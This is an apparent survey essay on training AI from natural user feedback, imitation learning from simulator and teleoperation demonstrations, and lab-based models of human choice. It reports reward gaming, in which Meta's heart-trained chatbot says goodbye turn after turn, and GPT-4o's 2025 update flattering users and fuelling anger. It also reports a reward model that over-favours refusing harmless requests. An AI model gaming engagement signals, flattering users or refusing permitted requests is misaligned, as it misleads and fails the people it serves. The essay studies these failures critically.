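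Longer use can be a sign that a product is working badly. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant inside Google. Conversations in which programmers sounded unhappy averaged about 10 turns, compared with about 6 for happy ones and 4 for neutral ones. Rewarding the assistant for long conversations might therefore have rewarded it for failing. Watch time can also mislead. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender for the Chinese video app Kuaishou that learns from watch time but corrects for each video's length, since long videos would otherwise look better than short ones.

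### Meta's love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. They do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chat model to get more love reactions.

They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day heart ratio was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already liked it may simply have given more hearts.

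The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages, sampled so that 10 percent had a heart. The model scored a new message with a heart above one without about 85 percent of the time. They then used it to score answers from ten versions of the chat model to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version. With only ten versions, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts hearts once a chat model starts to exploit it.

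They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts received alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million live prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts meant to provoke them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
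| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent rise means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues give a margin of error of 19 to 37 percent for this rise and just under 1 to 19 percent for the smaller one. They calculated these margins as if every prompt were independent, but one enthusiastic user can give many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger.

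The answers became more cheerful but not longer. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The trained versions also learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. When one user greeted the chatbot, a trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

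The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score came from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, and Han and colleagues introduced their method because annotators may not represent users. A lower score could mean worse answers, or only that users and annotators disagree. Worse answers seem likely, because the researchers found that the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They reported how many hearts each version earned but not whether its users came back more often, which was a main reason for choosing hearts.

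Meta relied less on user signals in another project, chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that trained annotators supplied the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five signals and kept two, thumbs-up and whether the user replied within ten minutes, to help select training examples. The annotators judged replies in conversations that came partly from live use. Seven of the eight models released this way increased user engagement in week-long tests, so annotators' choices can help improve live results if the developer keeps sampling real conversations. However, each release combined many changes, so the gains can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

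### Predicting dislikes

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a widely used Chinese assistant. It found only 65 explicit dislikes (0.16 percent), but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. It also found 756 "skims", in which the user sent the next message too soon to have read the answer.

They then tested whether 26 AI models could predict users' feedback from the conversation alone. Half of the 2,000 test cases had positive feedback and half had negative. Every model leaned towards predicting that the user was satisfied.

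| Model | Correct overall | Positive cases recognised | Negative cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (best untrained model) | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 (worst) | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 64.3% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| Judge trained on user feedback | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

The trained judge was a version of Hunyuan 3 that had learned from about 17,000 likes and dislikes. Its overall lead over Claude Opus 4.7 was small enough to be due to chance, but it was clearly better at spotting unhappy users. An AI judge without such training would miss many failures users notice. The most common failure in the benchmark was wordiness, which is worrying if annotators tend to reward long answers.

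The test cases were probably easier than ordinary feedback. One AI model proposed examples of failure, and another graded them for qualities such as credibility and severity. The researchers kept only the examples with high grades, which would exclude most cases where a user clicks "dislike" for no obvious reason.

Hong and colleagues also used the trained judge to grade new answers to 4,900 questions on which the assistant had originally failed. The judge accepted 57.1 percent of the answers from the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. No user saw these answers. To check the judge, five experts compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one the judge had rated good and one it had rated bad. On average, they preferred the "good" answer 83.3 percent of the time. This shows some agreement between the judge and the experts, but not that the people who asked the questions would have agreed with either.

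### Reading the next message

Users give feedback more often in follow-up messages than by clicking buttons. In the Google study, 372 programmers used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on 0.6 percent of turns, but an AI model found positive or negative sentiment in about 8 percent, nearly all of it negative. The model's labels matched people's in 75 percent of the cases that Nam and colleagues checked. A programmer's average sentiment over four weeks correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether she used the assistant in the next four weeks.

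Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained a reward model entirely on such messages, taken from a public collection of chatbot conversations. In a sample of 10,000, 82 percent of follow-up messages expressed no opinion, 17 percent were negative and 1 percent were positive. An AI model sorted the full collection into five levels of satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral level, which left 186,000 examples graded from 1 to 4. The reward is the grade the model expects:

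score = 1 + P(grade above 1) + P(grade above 2) + P(grade above 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

Praise was so rare that Peng and colleagues also counted relevant follow-up questions as a positive sign. That is a risky assumption, since people also ask follow-up questions when they haven't understood the answer.

Refusals caused a bigger problem. Some users complained when the chatbot rightly refused a harmful request, which made the refusal look like a bad answer. An AI model found and corrected 572 such cases among 186,000 labels. In one safety test, the smaller of the two reward models preferred a proper refusal 28.5 percent of the time without these corrections and 90.4 percent with them. But the corrections also made it favor refusals much too often. When the request was harmless and the helpful answer was right, its accuracy fell from 97 to 72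 percent, a drop the researchers don't discuss.

The larger reward model beat conventional ones, by 69.7 to 62.8 percent, on a difficult test of judging accuracy regardless of style. It was slightly worse than the best conventional model at predicting votes on Chatbot Arena. Drawing the same number of examples from ten times as many users also produced better reward models, which supports Brunswik's advice to sample widely.

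A developer can also show a user's follow-up message to a model and ask it to revise its answer. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports a test of this with 1,000 real complaints. A large model's revision addressed the complaint in 89 percent of cases when the model could see the complaint and 70 percent when it couldn't. For a small model, the figures were 53 and 26 percent. The researchers kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which was about half of them as judged by an AI model. This excludes cases such as a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, because the complaint reflects her own preference and not an error in the first recipe.

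An AI judge often failed to recognise the improvement. When only the revision that used the feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it just 34 percent of the time for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. These two figures are unreliable, because people often disagreed with the AI model that decided whether a revision had dealt with a real complaint. In a second test, the researchers planted the errors themselves, and people mostly agreed about which revisions had fixed them. The judge chose the corrected revision 55 percent of the time for the large model and 81 percent for the small one. A developer who relies on an AI judge could therefore wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless.

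### Careless comparisons

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to pick one. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read both answers. The developer also can't insert a test question with a known answer, because users write their own questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other, and looking at how often each user picks the stronger one. They assume that

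P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

where p is the share of attentive people who would prefer A, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks A 80 percent of the time, a half-attentive one 65 percent, and one who clicks at random 50 percent. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from her past choices, and the developer drops the least attentive users.

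In the main experiments, dropping the bottom fifth raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 points. Filtering didn't help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then looked alike.

These experiments used simulated users. A reward model made the attentive choices and the others were random, so all attentive users had the same taste. Real users' tastes vary, and someone who reads carefully but likes short answers may pick the weaker model half the time. The method would discard her as careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users first, but the developer would have to know which differences matter. Discarding users this way could bring the data closer to majority taste while appearing only to remove noise.

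### Who reacts

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 users are satisfied with an answer. One in 100 satisfied users clicks thumbs-up, and one in 20 dissatisfied users clicks thumbs-down. The developer sees 80 thumbs-up and 100 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 44 percent, even though 80 percent of users are satisfied. The developer would see the same counts if only 44 percent of users were satisfied and both groups were equally likely to click.

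More clicks would not show which is true. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes adding two rough assumptions, one about how often people give a thumbs-up and one about how much more readily they give a thumbs-down. In the example, knowing that dissatisfied users are five times as likely to click would be enough to recover the 80 percent. The paper tests the method on a public dataset with simulated clicks, so the test doesn't show how easily a developer could find the right number for a real product.

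The people who react may also want different things from those who don't. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in emotional conversations, so a reward model trained on them learns more from people seeking companionship than from people checking a train time. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports an experiment on news rankings in which people with more extreme views engaged more actively. A personalised ranking that rewarded engagement moved extreme items up the list, and clicks on them rose by about 20 percent among left- and right-leaning users. An active minority had changed what everyone else saw and clicked on, and an AI product that keeps retraining on its users' reactions could drift in the same way.

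### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

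Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the new version, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said it will block a release over such doubts even when user tests look good.

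OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The user test is stronger evidence, because its results were misleading even though it took place in the real product with real users. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A compliment may be pleasant once but tiresome or harmful after a week. User feedback is still useful, since feedback after the release helped OpenAI notice the problem.

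*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could weaken people's control over their own beliefs or decisions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. However, the ratings applied to whole conversations, and the same users might have liked a more careful answer just as much.

### Is behaviour in use the right standard?

People who defend behaviour as the standard can argue that users know their own purposes better than any annotator or developer does. They can also cite long-running experiments, described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), in which several platforms kept some users on a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platform and were more likely to leave than users whose feeds favoured posts they were likely to engage with, and the difference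 lasted for months or years. If the engagement-based feeds only exploited passing impulses, one might expect people to tire of them. But people might also keep coming back out of habit, and those feeds used many criteria besides engagement.

The best evidence against this view comes from asking people about what they clicked on. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological one. The engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to political opponents. Users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts the ranking selected. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources,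 but their engagement showed no such preference. A feed based on what they said they wanted differed more from the engagement-based feed than a random feed did.

What people say they want is also an imperfect standard. As List's model predicts, someone answering a survey may claim to want serious news because it makes her look good. Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference reduced angry and partisan posts but might show people more of what they already agreed with. The news study found no such narrowing, so the size of this risk is unclear.

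Votes have the same limits as clicks. *Too Good to Be Real?* examined 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because votes also depend on how many people see a post, it ranked each answer only against others to the same question. Answers with more votes tended to be more emotional and more vividly written, while explicit reasoning was associated with slightly fewer votes. Votes may be a fair guide to what people enjoy reading on a discussion site, but it would be dangerous to use them to train an assistant that answers medical questions.

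Behaviour in use is the right standard for predicting what users will click. But a click helps in deciding what a system should do only to the extent that the user could judge the answer when she clicked. She can tell at once whether an answer is too long or its tone is grating, but usually not whether its facts are right or its advice will work out. It would make sense to use immediate reactions to train length and tone, check facts separately, and ask people about advice after they have had time to act on it.

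Time spent is a weaker standard than a deliberate reaction. Kuaishou reported success as a 0.5 to 0.7 percent increase in time spent in the app, and Nie and colleagues aimed to increase engagement. More time may mean more enjoyment when someone is chatting with a character for fun. But a traveller who gets the right platform number in one message and closes the app has had excellent service, and that exchange would count as a failure if judged by engagement.

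### Consent

Users often contribute training data just by using the product, whereas annotators agree to a job and get paid for it. Han and colleagues analysed conversations under Meta AI's terms of service after removing identifying details, and an internal review judged the risk to be minimal. Hong and colleagues used only conversations from people who had joined a voluntary programme.

Asking for explicit permission is fairer to users, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, as in laboratory studies. They may also behave differently once they know their feedback is used for training, like the music listeners who chose songs with their future recommendations in mind. Relying on the terms of service covers nearly everyone, including people who don't know that a heart can be used to train a model. The most useful examples may also be the most private. Hearts are most common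 in personal writing and in conversations where people bond with the chatbot, so a developer who trains on them will draw heavily on material that people might never have agreed to share with a researcher.

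## Demonstrations given in simulators, studios and teleoperation rigs

Unlike a chat assistant, a robot that can't yet fold a shirt has no users whose reactions it can learn from. Its developer has to record people doing the task, often in a simulator or studio, or through a teleoperation rig, which lets a person control the robot remotely.

### How small errors compound

In its simplest form, imitation learning trains a policy to predict what a demonstrator did at each moment from what she saw. The training data covers only situations that the demonstrator's actions led to, but once the policy is in control, its own actions determine which situations come up. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, it reaches a position where no demonstrator drove. It has no example of how to steer back, so it may drift further.

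Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage:

policy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + T² × ε

T is the number of steps in the task, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in the situations the demonstrator encountered. The square appears because the policy can fail to recover from a mistake, in which case a mistake at the first step ruins all T steps, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.001, a policy that never recovers gets about 5 steps wrong per attempt on average, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers at once.

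Their remedy, called DAgger, lets the policy act and asks the expert what she would have done in each situation it reaches. The developer adds her answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The limit then becomes

policy's total cost ≤ demonstrator's total cost + u × T × ε

where ε is now the policy's error in the situations it reaches itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a mistake is irreparable, u can be as large as T, and the square returns.

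Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert steered the kart, and a simple policy learned to copy her. Training on more of her laps didn't make the policy fall off less often, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with about one lap of data. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck up against obstacles, a position the expert had never been in.

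The problem can be worse when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't help. This is a worst-case result, so many real tasks will be easier. Many robot policies now predict several actions at once, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) analyses a worst case in which errors can grow as 2^H over H steps, while chunks of k actions limit the growth to roughly (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 20 steps, chunks of 10 reduce the factor from about a million to about 120, if the policy can predict the whole chunk well.

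### When the demonstrator behaves differently

These results all assume that the expert's actions are the right ones to copy. Suppose people brake later in a simulator than on a road because a crash can't hurt them. With DAgger, the same people would show, in the same simulator, what they would do in the situations the policy reaches. They would still brake late, and the policy would learn to brake late more reliably.

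More simulator data can reduce compounding error, which is a covariate shift that the policy itself causes, but it can't reduce late braking, which is a response shift. DAgger may even add a response shift, because the expert has to indicate how she would steer while the policy is steering. She doesn't feel the car respond to her, so she may turn the wheel further than she would if she were driving.

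### Driving simulators

Researchers have studied this kind of response shift most thoroughly in driving simulators. A simulator has absolute validity if measures of driving, such as average speed, have the same values in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions affects driving in the same direction in both, though some researchers also expect the effect to be of similar size. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of comparing sober and drunk drivers. If people weave more in the simulator than on the road, it lacks absolute validity for weaving, but it can still have relative validity if alcohol makes them weave more in both.

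Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that compared simulated driving directly with driving on a road. In about half of them, the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity, and in a third the results were not valid. More realistic simulators were not consistently more valid. An earlier review by Mullen and colleagues, *Simulator Validity*, concluded that relative validity is enough for most research and training, but that researchers who need absolute values will generally have to measure them on the road. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, report that only six of the 33 studies in that earlier review showed absolute validity. They add that "absolute validity" usually means only that a study found no statistically significant difference, which may just reflect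 a small sample.

Imitation needs absolute validity because a policy copies the values themselves. An experiment on sleep loss shows how far off simulator values can be even when the direction of the effect is right. Koopmans, Doll and colleagues (2023), in *Fit for purpose of on-the-road driving and simulated driving*, had 24 men drive on a Dutch highway and in a simulator, both rested and after a night without sleep. They measured weaving as the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane.

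| | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, in the morning | 30.1 cm | 21.3 cm |
| After a night without sleep | 40.3 cm | 24.1 cm |
| Increase | about 10 cm | about 2.8 cm |

A researcher who wants to know whether sleep loss impairs driving would get the right answer from either the simulator data or the road data. But a policy that copied the rested drivers in the simulator would weave about 40 percent more than one that copied them on the road. Subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't correct this, because the gap between simulator and road was 9 cm for rested drivers and 16 cm for tired ones. Koopmans and colleagues suggest that the lack of consequences in a simulator may make people less afraid and less vigilant.

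The road test also differed from everyday driving, because a driving instructor with a second set of controls sat beside each participant and a research assistant operated the equipment. People may weave more when they drive alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much driving in the simulator differs from ordinary driving. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports that truck drivers also left their lanes more often in a simulator, 0.48 times per minute compared with 0.19 on the road.

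Performance in a simulator may also fail to show who drives well on the road. Groeger and Murphy had 30 people take a road test with a professional examiner and drive in two simulators, one built around a real car and the other on a desktop, in varying order. People drove much the same way in both simulators, but how they drove there was hardly related to the errors the examiner recorded. This may be partly because the simulators measured things like speed and reaction time, while the examiner counted faults. Still, a developer who chose demonstrators by their simulator performance might not get the best drivers.

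Carmakers can avoid much of this artificiality by training models on logs of ordinary driving. Developers of household robots have no comparable logs, because few robots do housework yet.

### What a teleoperation rig changes

A teleoperator typically wears a virtual reality headset or moves a pair of controllers, and the robot follows. The robot often responds with a delay, and many rigs don't let operators feel what the gripper is touching. They have to judge by eye whether it is holding a cup, which makes them slow and cautious. In *EgoHumanoid* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026), operators moved a humanoid robot with a fixed set of commands, such as forward, turn and squat. They closed its hand with a trigger, and the data recorded the hand only as open or closed, so they couldn't demonstrate how gently to hold a toy.

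Operators took 62 seconds on average to complete an episode that took people 40 seconds with their own hands. Teleoperation also tends to keep recording in a laboratory, because moving a humanoid and its equipment into homes and shops is often impractical. *EgoLoAF* (2026), another humanoid project, needed two people to record each teleoperated demonstration but only one when people did the task themselves.

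A slow demonstration can still be the right one for a robot to copy, because its arm may be unable to move as fast as a human hand. Teleoperation also records the exact commands that moved the robot. With a video of a person, software has to estimate where the hands were and convert their movements into ones the robot can make. A video of someone tidying her own kitchen may therefore be hard for a robot to learn from, even if it has high ecological validity as a record of how people tidy.

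### Human hands against robot arms

Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *HumanScale*, trained one copy of a model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video from head-mounted cameras and another on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot data. They then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. The two copies predicted the robot's actions about equally well in new recordings of those tasks. On 25 other tasks, the copy first trained on human video had about 20 percent lower error. Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours did not consistently improve predictions on these other tasks.

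Matching the data by hours favours human video, because people work faster. In the 100-hour samples, the human video contained about 45,000 separate movements and the robot data about 8,000. Comparing equal hours is fair for a developer who pays by the hour, but it doesn't show that each human demonstration is better. Ma and colleagues also report 90 percent success with unfamiliar objects on a real robot. The comparison model in that test had no initial training on either kind of recording, so the result can't show that human video is better than robot data.

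*Open-HumanWAM* (2026) repeated the comparison and measured how often a simulated robot completed its tasks. Human video gave better results than robot data from 500 hours upwards, and 1,000 hours of human video outperformed 5,000 hours of robot data. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, used much less data, recording 30 minutes of demonstrations per task either from a person wearing camera glasses or through teleoperation. They tested the resulting policies on a real robot. The two policies used different models, which could explain part of the large difference in success. The human recordings also contained more examples, since a demonstration took about 40 seconds by hand and about 60 through teleoperation.

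For a household robot, the more important test is a home it has never worked in. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) had robot data from several homes for tidying spice racks and dressers. They recorded about three hours of people doing each task in another home, added this to the training data, and tested the robot there. Shi and colleagues similarly trained their humanoid on 100 robot episodes from the laboratory and 300 human episodes from everyday places for each task.

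| Source | Test | Data | Robot recordings only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Simulated tasks in new scenes | 5,000 hours of either kind before final training | 45.6% | 52.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Four real tasks | 30 minutes of either kind per task | 51.2% | 92.5% |
| Kareer and colleagues | Spice rack in a home new to the robot | Human recordings added | 32% | 71% |
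| Kareer and colleagues | Dresser in a home new to the robot | Human recordings added | 25% | 50% |
| Shi and colleagues | Four humanoid tasks outside the laboratory | Human recordings added | 31% | 82% |

The last three rows don't compare equal amounts of data. The human recordings also came from the same places where the researchers tested the robot, so the training data included the home even though the robot was new to it. These results show that a person with a camera can prepare a robot for a particular home, but not how well the robot would do in a home nobody had filmed.

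Shi and colleagues kept the amount of data fixed at 100 robot and 300 human episodes, varied the number of places the human episodes came from, and tested the robot somewhere that appeared in none of them. The score for throwing away rubbish was 57.5 percent with robot data alone, 75 percent with human episodes from one or two places, and 82.5 percent with three. They conclude that variety of places drives the improvement. But most of the improvement came from adding human episodes from a single place, and with about 20 trials per test, the final 7.5-point gain could easily be chance.

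Training on both human and robot data often works better than training on either alone. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, EgoMimic, in which two hours of robot data plus one hour of human data scored 128 points, against 74 for three hours of robot data. In another, DexWild, robots trained on both kinds succeeded 68.5 percent of the time in new environments, nearly four times as often as those trained on robot data alone, but too large a share of human data made the results worse. Robot data seems to matter most for precise handling. Shi and colleagues tested a humanoid on taking a toy from a shop display and putting it in a cart. It grasped the toy in 5 percent of trials after training on human episodes alone, 15 percent after robot episodes alone, and 60 percent after both.

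### Natural places and natural behaviour

None of these comparisons isolates natural behaviour. Human recordings differ from teleoperated ones in the body doing the task, the speed, the number of examples and often the place. Human recordings can also be staged. Kareer and colleagues told people to do each task repeatedly and keep their hands in view of the camera, so that the human recordings would differ from the robot data only in appearance and movement.

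*EgoLive* (2026) makes the most explicit claim to ecological validity. It contains 1,680 hours of first-person video from homes, shops, pharmacies and other workplaces. Its evidence is that the places are real, the camera is light, and the videos show a wider range of objects and actions than two other collections. But recruited operators made most of the recordings, which typically last one to three minutes and show a single activity. Someone who puts on a camera to record herself stocking a shelf may do it more neatly than she would on a busy afternoon. A researcher could test this by comparing these videos with footage of the same people at work when they weren't recording for a dataset, and checking how often they pause, use one hand or leave things half done.

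### Acted emotion and read speech

Speech researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer, because it is easier to record an actor pretending to be angry than to get a good recording of real anger. The best-known collections of emotional speech consist mainly of acted or semi-scripted recordings, and *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) notes that the emotions in them are often exaggerated.

Exaggeration makes emotions easier to recognise. For *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), actors performed scripted lines at different intensities and also improvised. Listeners recognised the emotion in 88 percent of the high-intensity performances but only 69 percent of the low-intensity ones, and improvised speech fell in between. This suggests that much of the difference between scripted and improvised recordings comes from how strongly people express the emotion. A system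 trained on strong performances may miss mild irritation in a phone call. The improvising speakers were still actors in a recording session, so real irritation could differ even more from the scripted performances.

Reading aloud also changes speech. *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) cites research in which depression detection produced 25 percent fewer errors with spontaneous speech than with read speech. Spontaneous speech seems to contain signs of depression that reading aloud hides. The comparison doesn't show how a system trained on read speech would perform in conversation.

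Natural speech is still harder for current systems, according to *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026), which used a 2025 competition on emotion in podcast recordings as its test. Background noise and the rarity of some emotions add to the difficulty, so the difference between acted and natural speech isn't the only cause. Systems trained on acted speech also don't always do worse on spontaneous speech. *AffectDF* (2026) tested detectors of artificially generated voices, using the same voice generators on acted and spontaneous emotional speech. Several detectors trained on acted speech were better at spotting fakes of spontaneous speech, while other results went the opposite way. Developers therefore can't estimate performance on spontaneous speech by subtracting a fixed amount from results on acted speech, and have to test it directly.

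### When staged demonstrations are better

Some behaviour is too dangerous to record naturally. TRL's *Digicar Validation Study* gives the example of using a smartphone while driving on a motorway. Koopmans and colleagues point out that researchers can test high doses of alcohol or drugs in a simulator with medical help nearby. DAgger is also much safer in a simulator, because on a real road a partly trained policy would be steering the car.

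A simulator can also produce rare events on demand. In Groeger and Murphy's experiment, a pedestrian walked out in front of each driver six times in about half an hour, leaving two or four seconds to react. If the driver was too late, the pedestrian jumped out of the way. A developer might have to search through a lot of ordinary driving to find six such cases. But drivers who have already seen several pedestrians step out are probably watching for the next one, so their reaction times may be too short to copy.

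Tidier recordings can be easier to learn from. *EgoVerse* (2026), a study across several laboratories, found that more human data generally improved robot policies, but that the benefit depended on how well the recordings matched what the robot was supposed to learn. In *Zeva-Ego* (2026), a person mimicked the robot's movements in front of the robot's own camera. People don't naturally do housework this way, but adding 50 such recordings to 10 robot demonstrations raised the success rate by 55 percentage points on one task and 40 on another.

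Natural demonstrations also contain few mistakes, because skilled people rarely make them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that having experts deliberately explore beyond their usual path during demonstrations can greatly reduce compounding error. The expert in the racing game had no reason to drive towards the edge of the track, so to teach the policy how to get back, somebody would have to put the kart there on purpose and record how she steers away.

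## Models of human behaviour built from laboratory tasks

Developers sometimes need to model a person rather than train a household robot to take over the person's task by imitating demonstrations. A delivery robot has to predict whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Developers can train a chat assistant with simulated users, which are faster and cheaper than real ones. When a customer chooses the slower train, a travel assistant has to infer what she wants, since she may hate changing trains or may not have noticed the faster one.

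The same model of human behaviour could serve all three purposes, but its errors have different consequences in each. A wrong prediction becomes obvious when the pedestrian does something else. If a simulated user is unrealistic, the assistant trained with it learns habits that fail with real people. A wrong inference about what the customer wanted may never be discovered, because nobody can observe that directly.

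### Thirteen thousand gambles

Choices between gambles are the best-studied case of predicting human behaviour. The early datasets were too small for training an off-the-shelf machine learning method on people's decisions, an approach that *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) notes may tempt an engineer. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between two gambles, such as a sure $4 or a 50 percent chance of $10. Their dataset, choices13k, covers more than 13,000 pairs of gambles, of which they analysed 9,831. The largest earlier dataset had fewer than 300.

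Researchers trained neural networks to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. A simple network, which valued each gamble separately, correctly predicted the more popular one in 81.4 percent of problems. The most flexible network, in which one gamble could affect the value of the other, reached 84.8 percent and beat every existing theory. The findings held up on 1,000 new problems with new participants, but those participants also took part online.

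Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, checked whether such networks also predict choices made in a laboratory. They used transfer testing, which means training a network on one dataset and testing it on another. In the laboratory dataset, CPC15, 446 participants at two Israeli universities chose between gambles in the same format. This dataset was too small to train a network from scratch, so the network first learned from the predictions of an older psychological model, a technique from Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*. The table converts the squared errors into typical errors in percentage points, for networks that were all pretrained this way.

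| Network trained on | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory choices | 7 points | 17 points |
| Online choices | 12 points | 10 points |
| Laboratory choices, with noise added afterwards | 12 points | 12 points |

Each network did best on the kind of data it was trained on. The online dataset was far larger, so a network trained on it should have done well on the laboratory problems too if people had behaved alike in both settings.

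### Finding the noise

Because the two datasets contained different gambles, Thomas and colleagues compared the two networks' predictions for the same gambles. The predictions diverged most when one gamble was clearly better, such as a 60 percent chance of $10 against a 50 percent chance of $10. In problems of this kind, the share of people choosing the better gamble was mostly between 84 and 100 percent in the laboratory, but between 62 and 97 percent online.

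Thomas and colleagues suspected decision noise, meaning inconsistency that has nothing to do with the gambles. They tested this by adding noise to the laboratory network's predictions in two steps. If p is the share of people the network expects to choose A, then

p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.62 × ln(p / (1 − p))))

online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × p₁

The first step pulls every prediction towards 50 percent, and the second treats 27.6 percent of participants as guessing at random. If the network predicts that 95 percent of people will choose A, the first step lowers this to 86 percent and the second lowers it further to 76 percent. A prediction of 60 percent falls to 55 percent after both steps.

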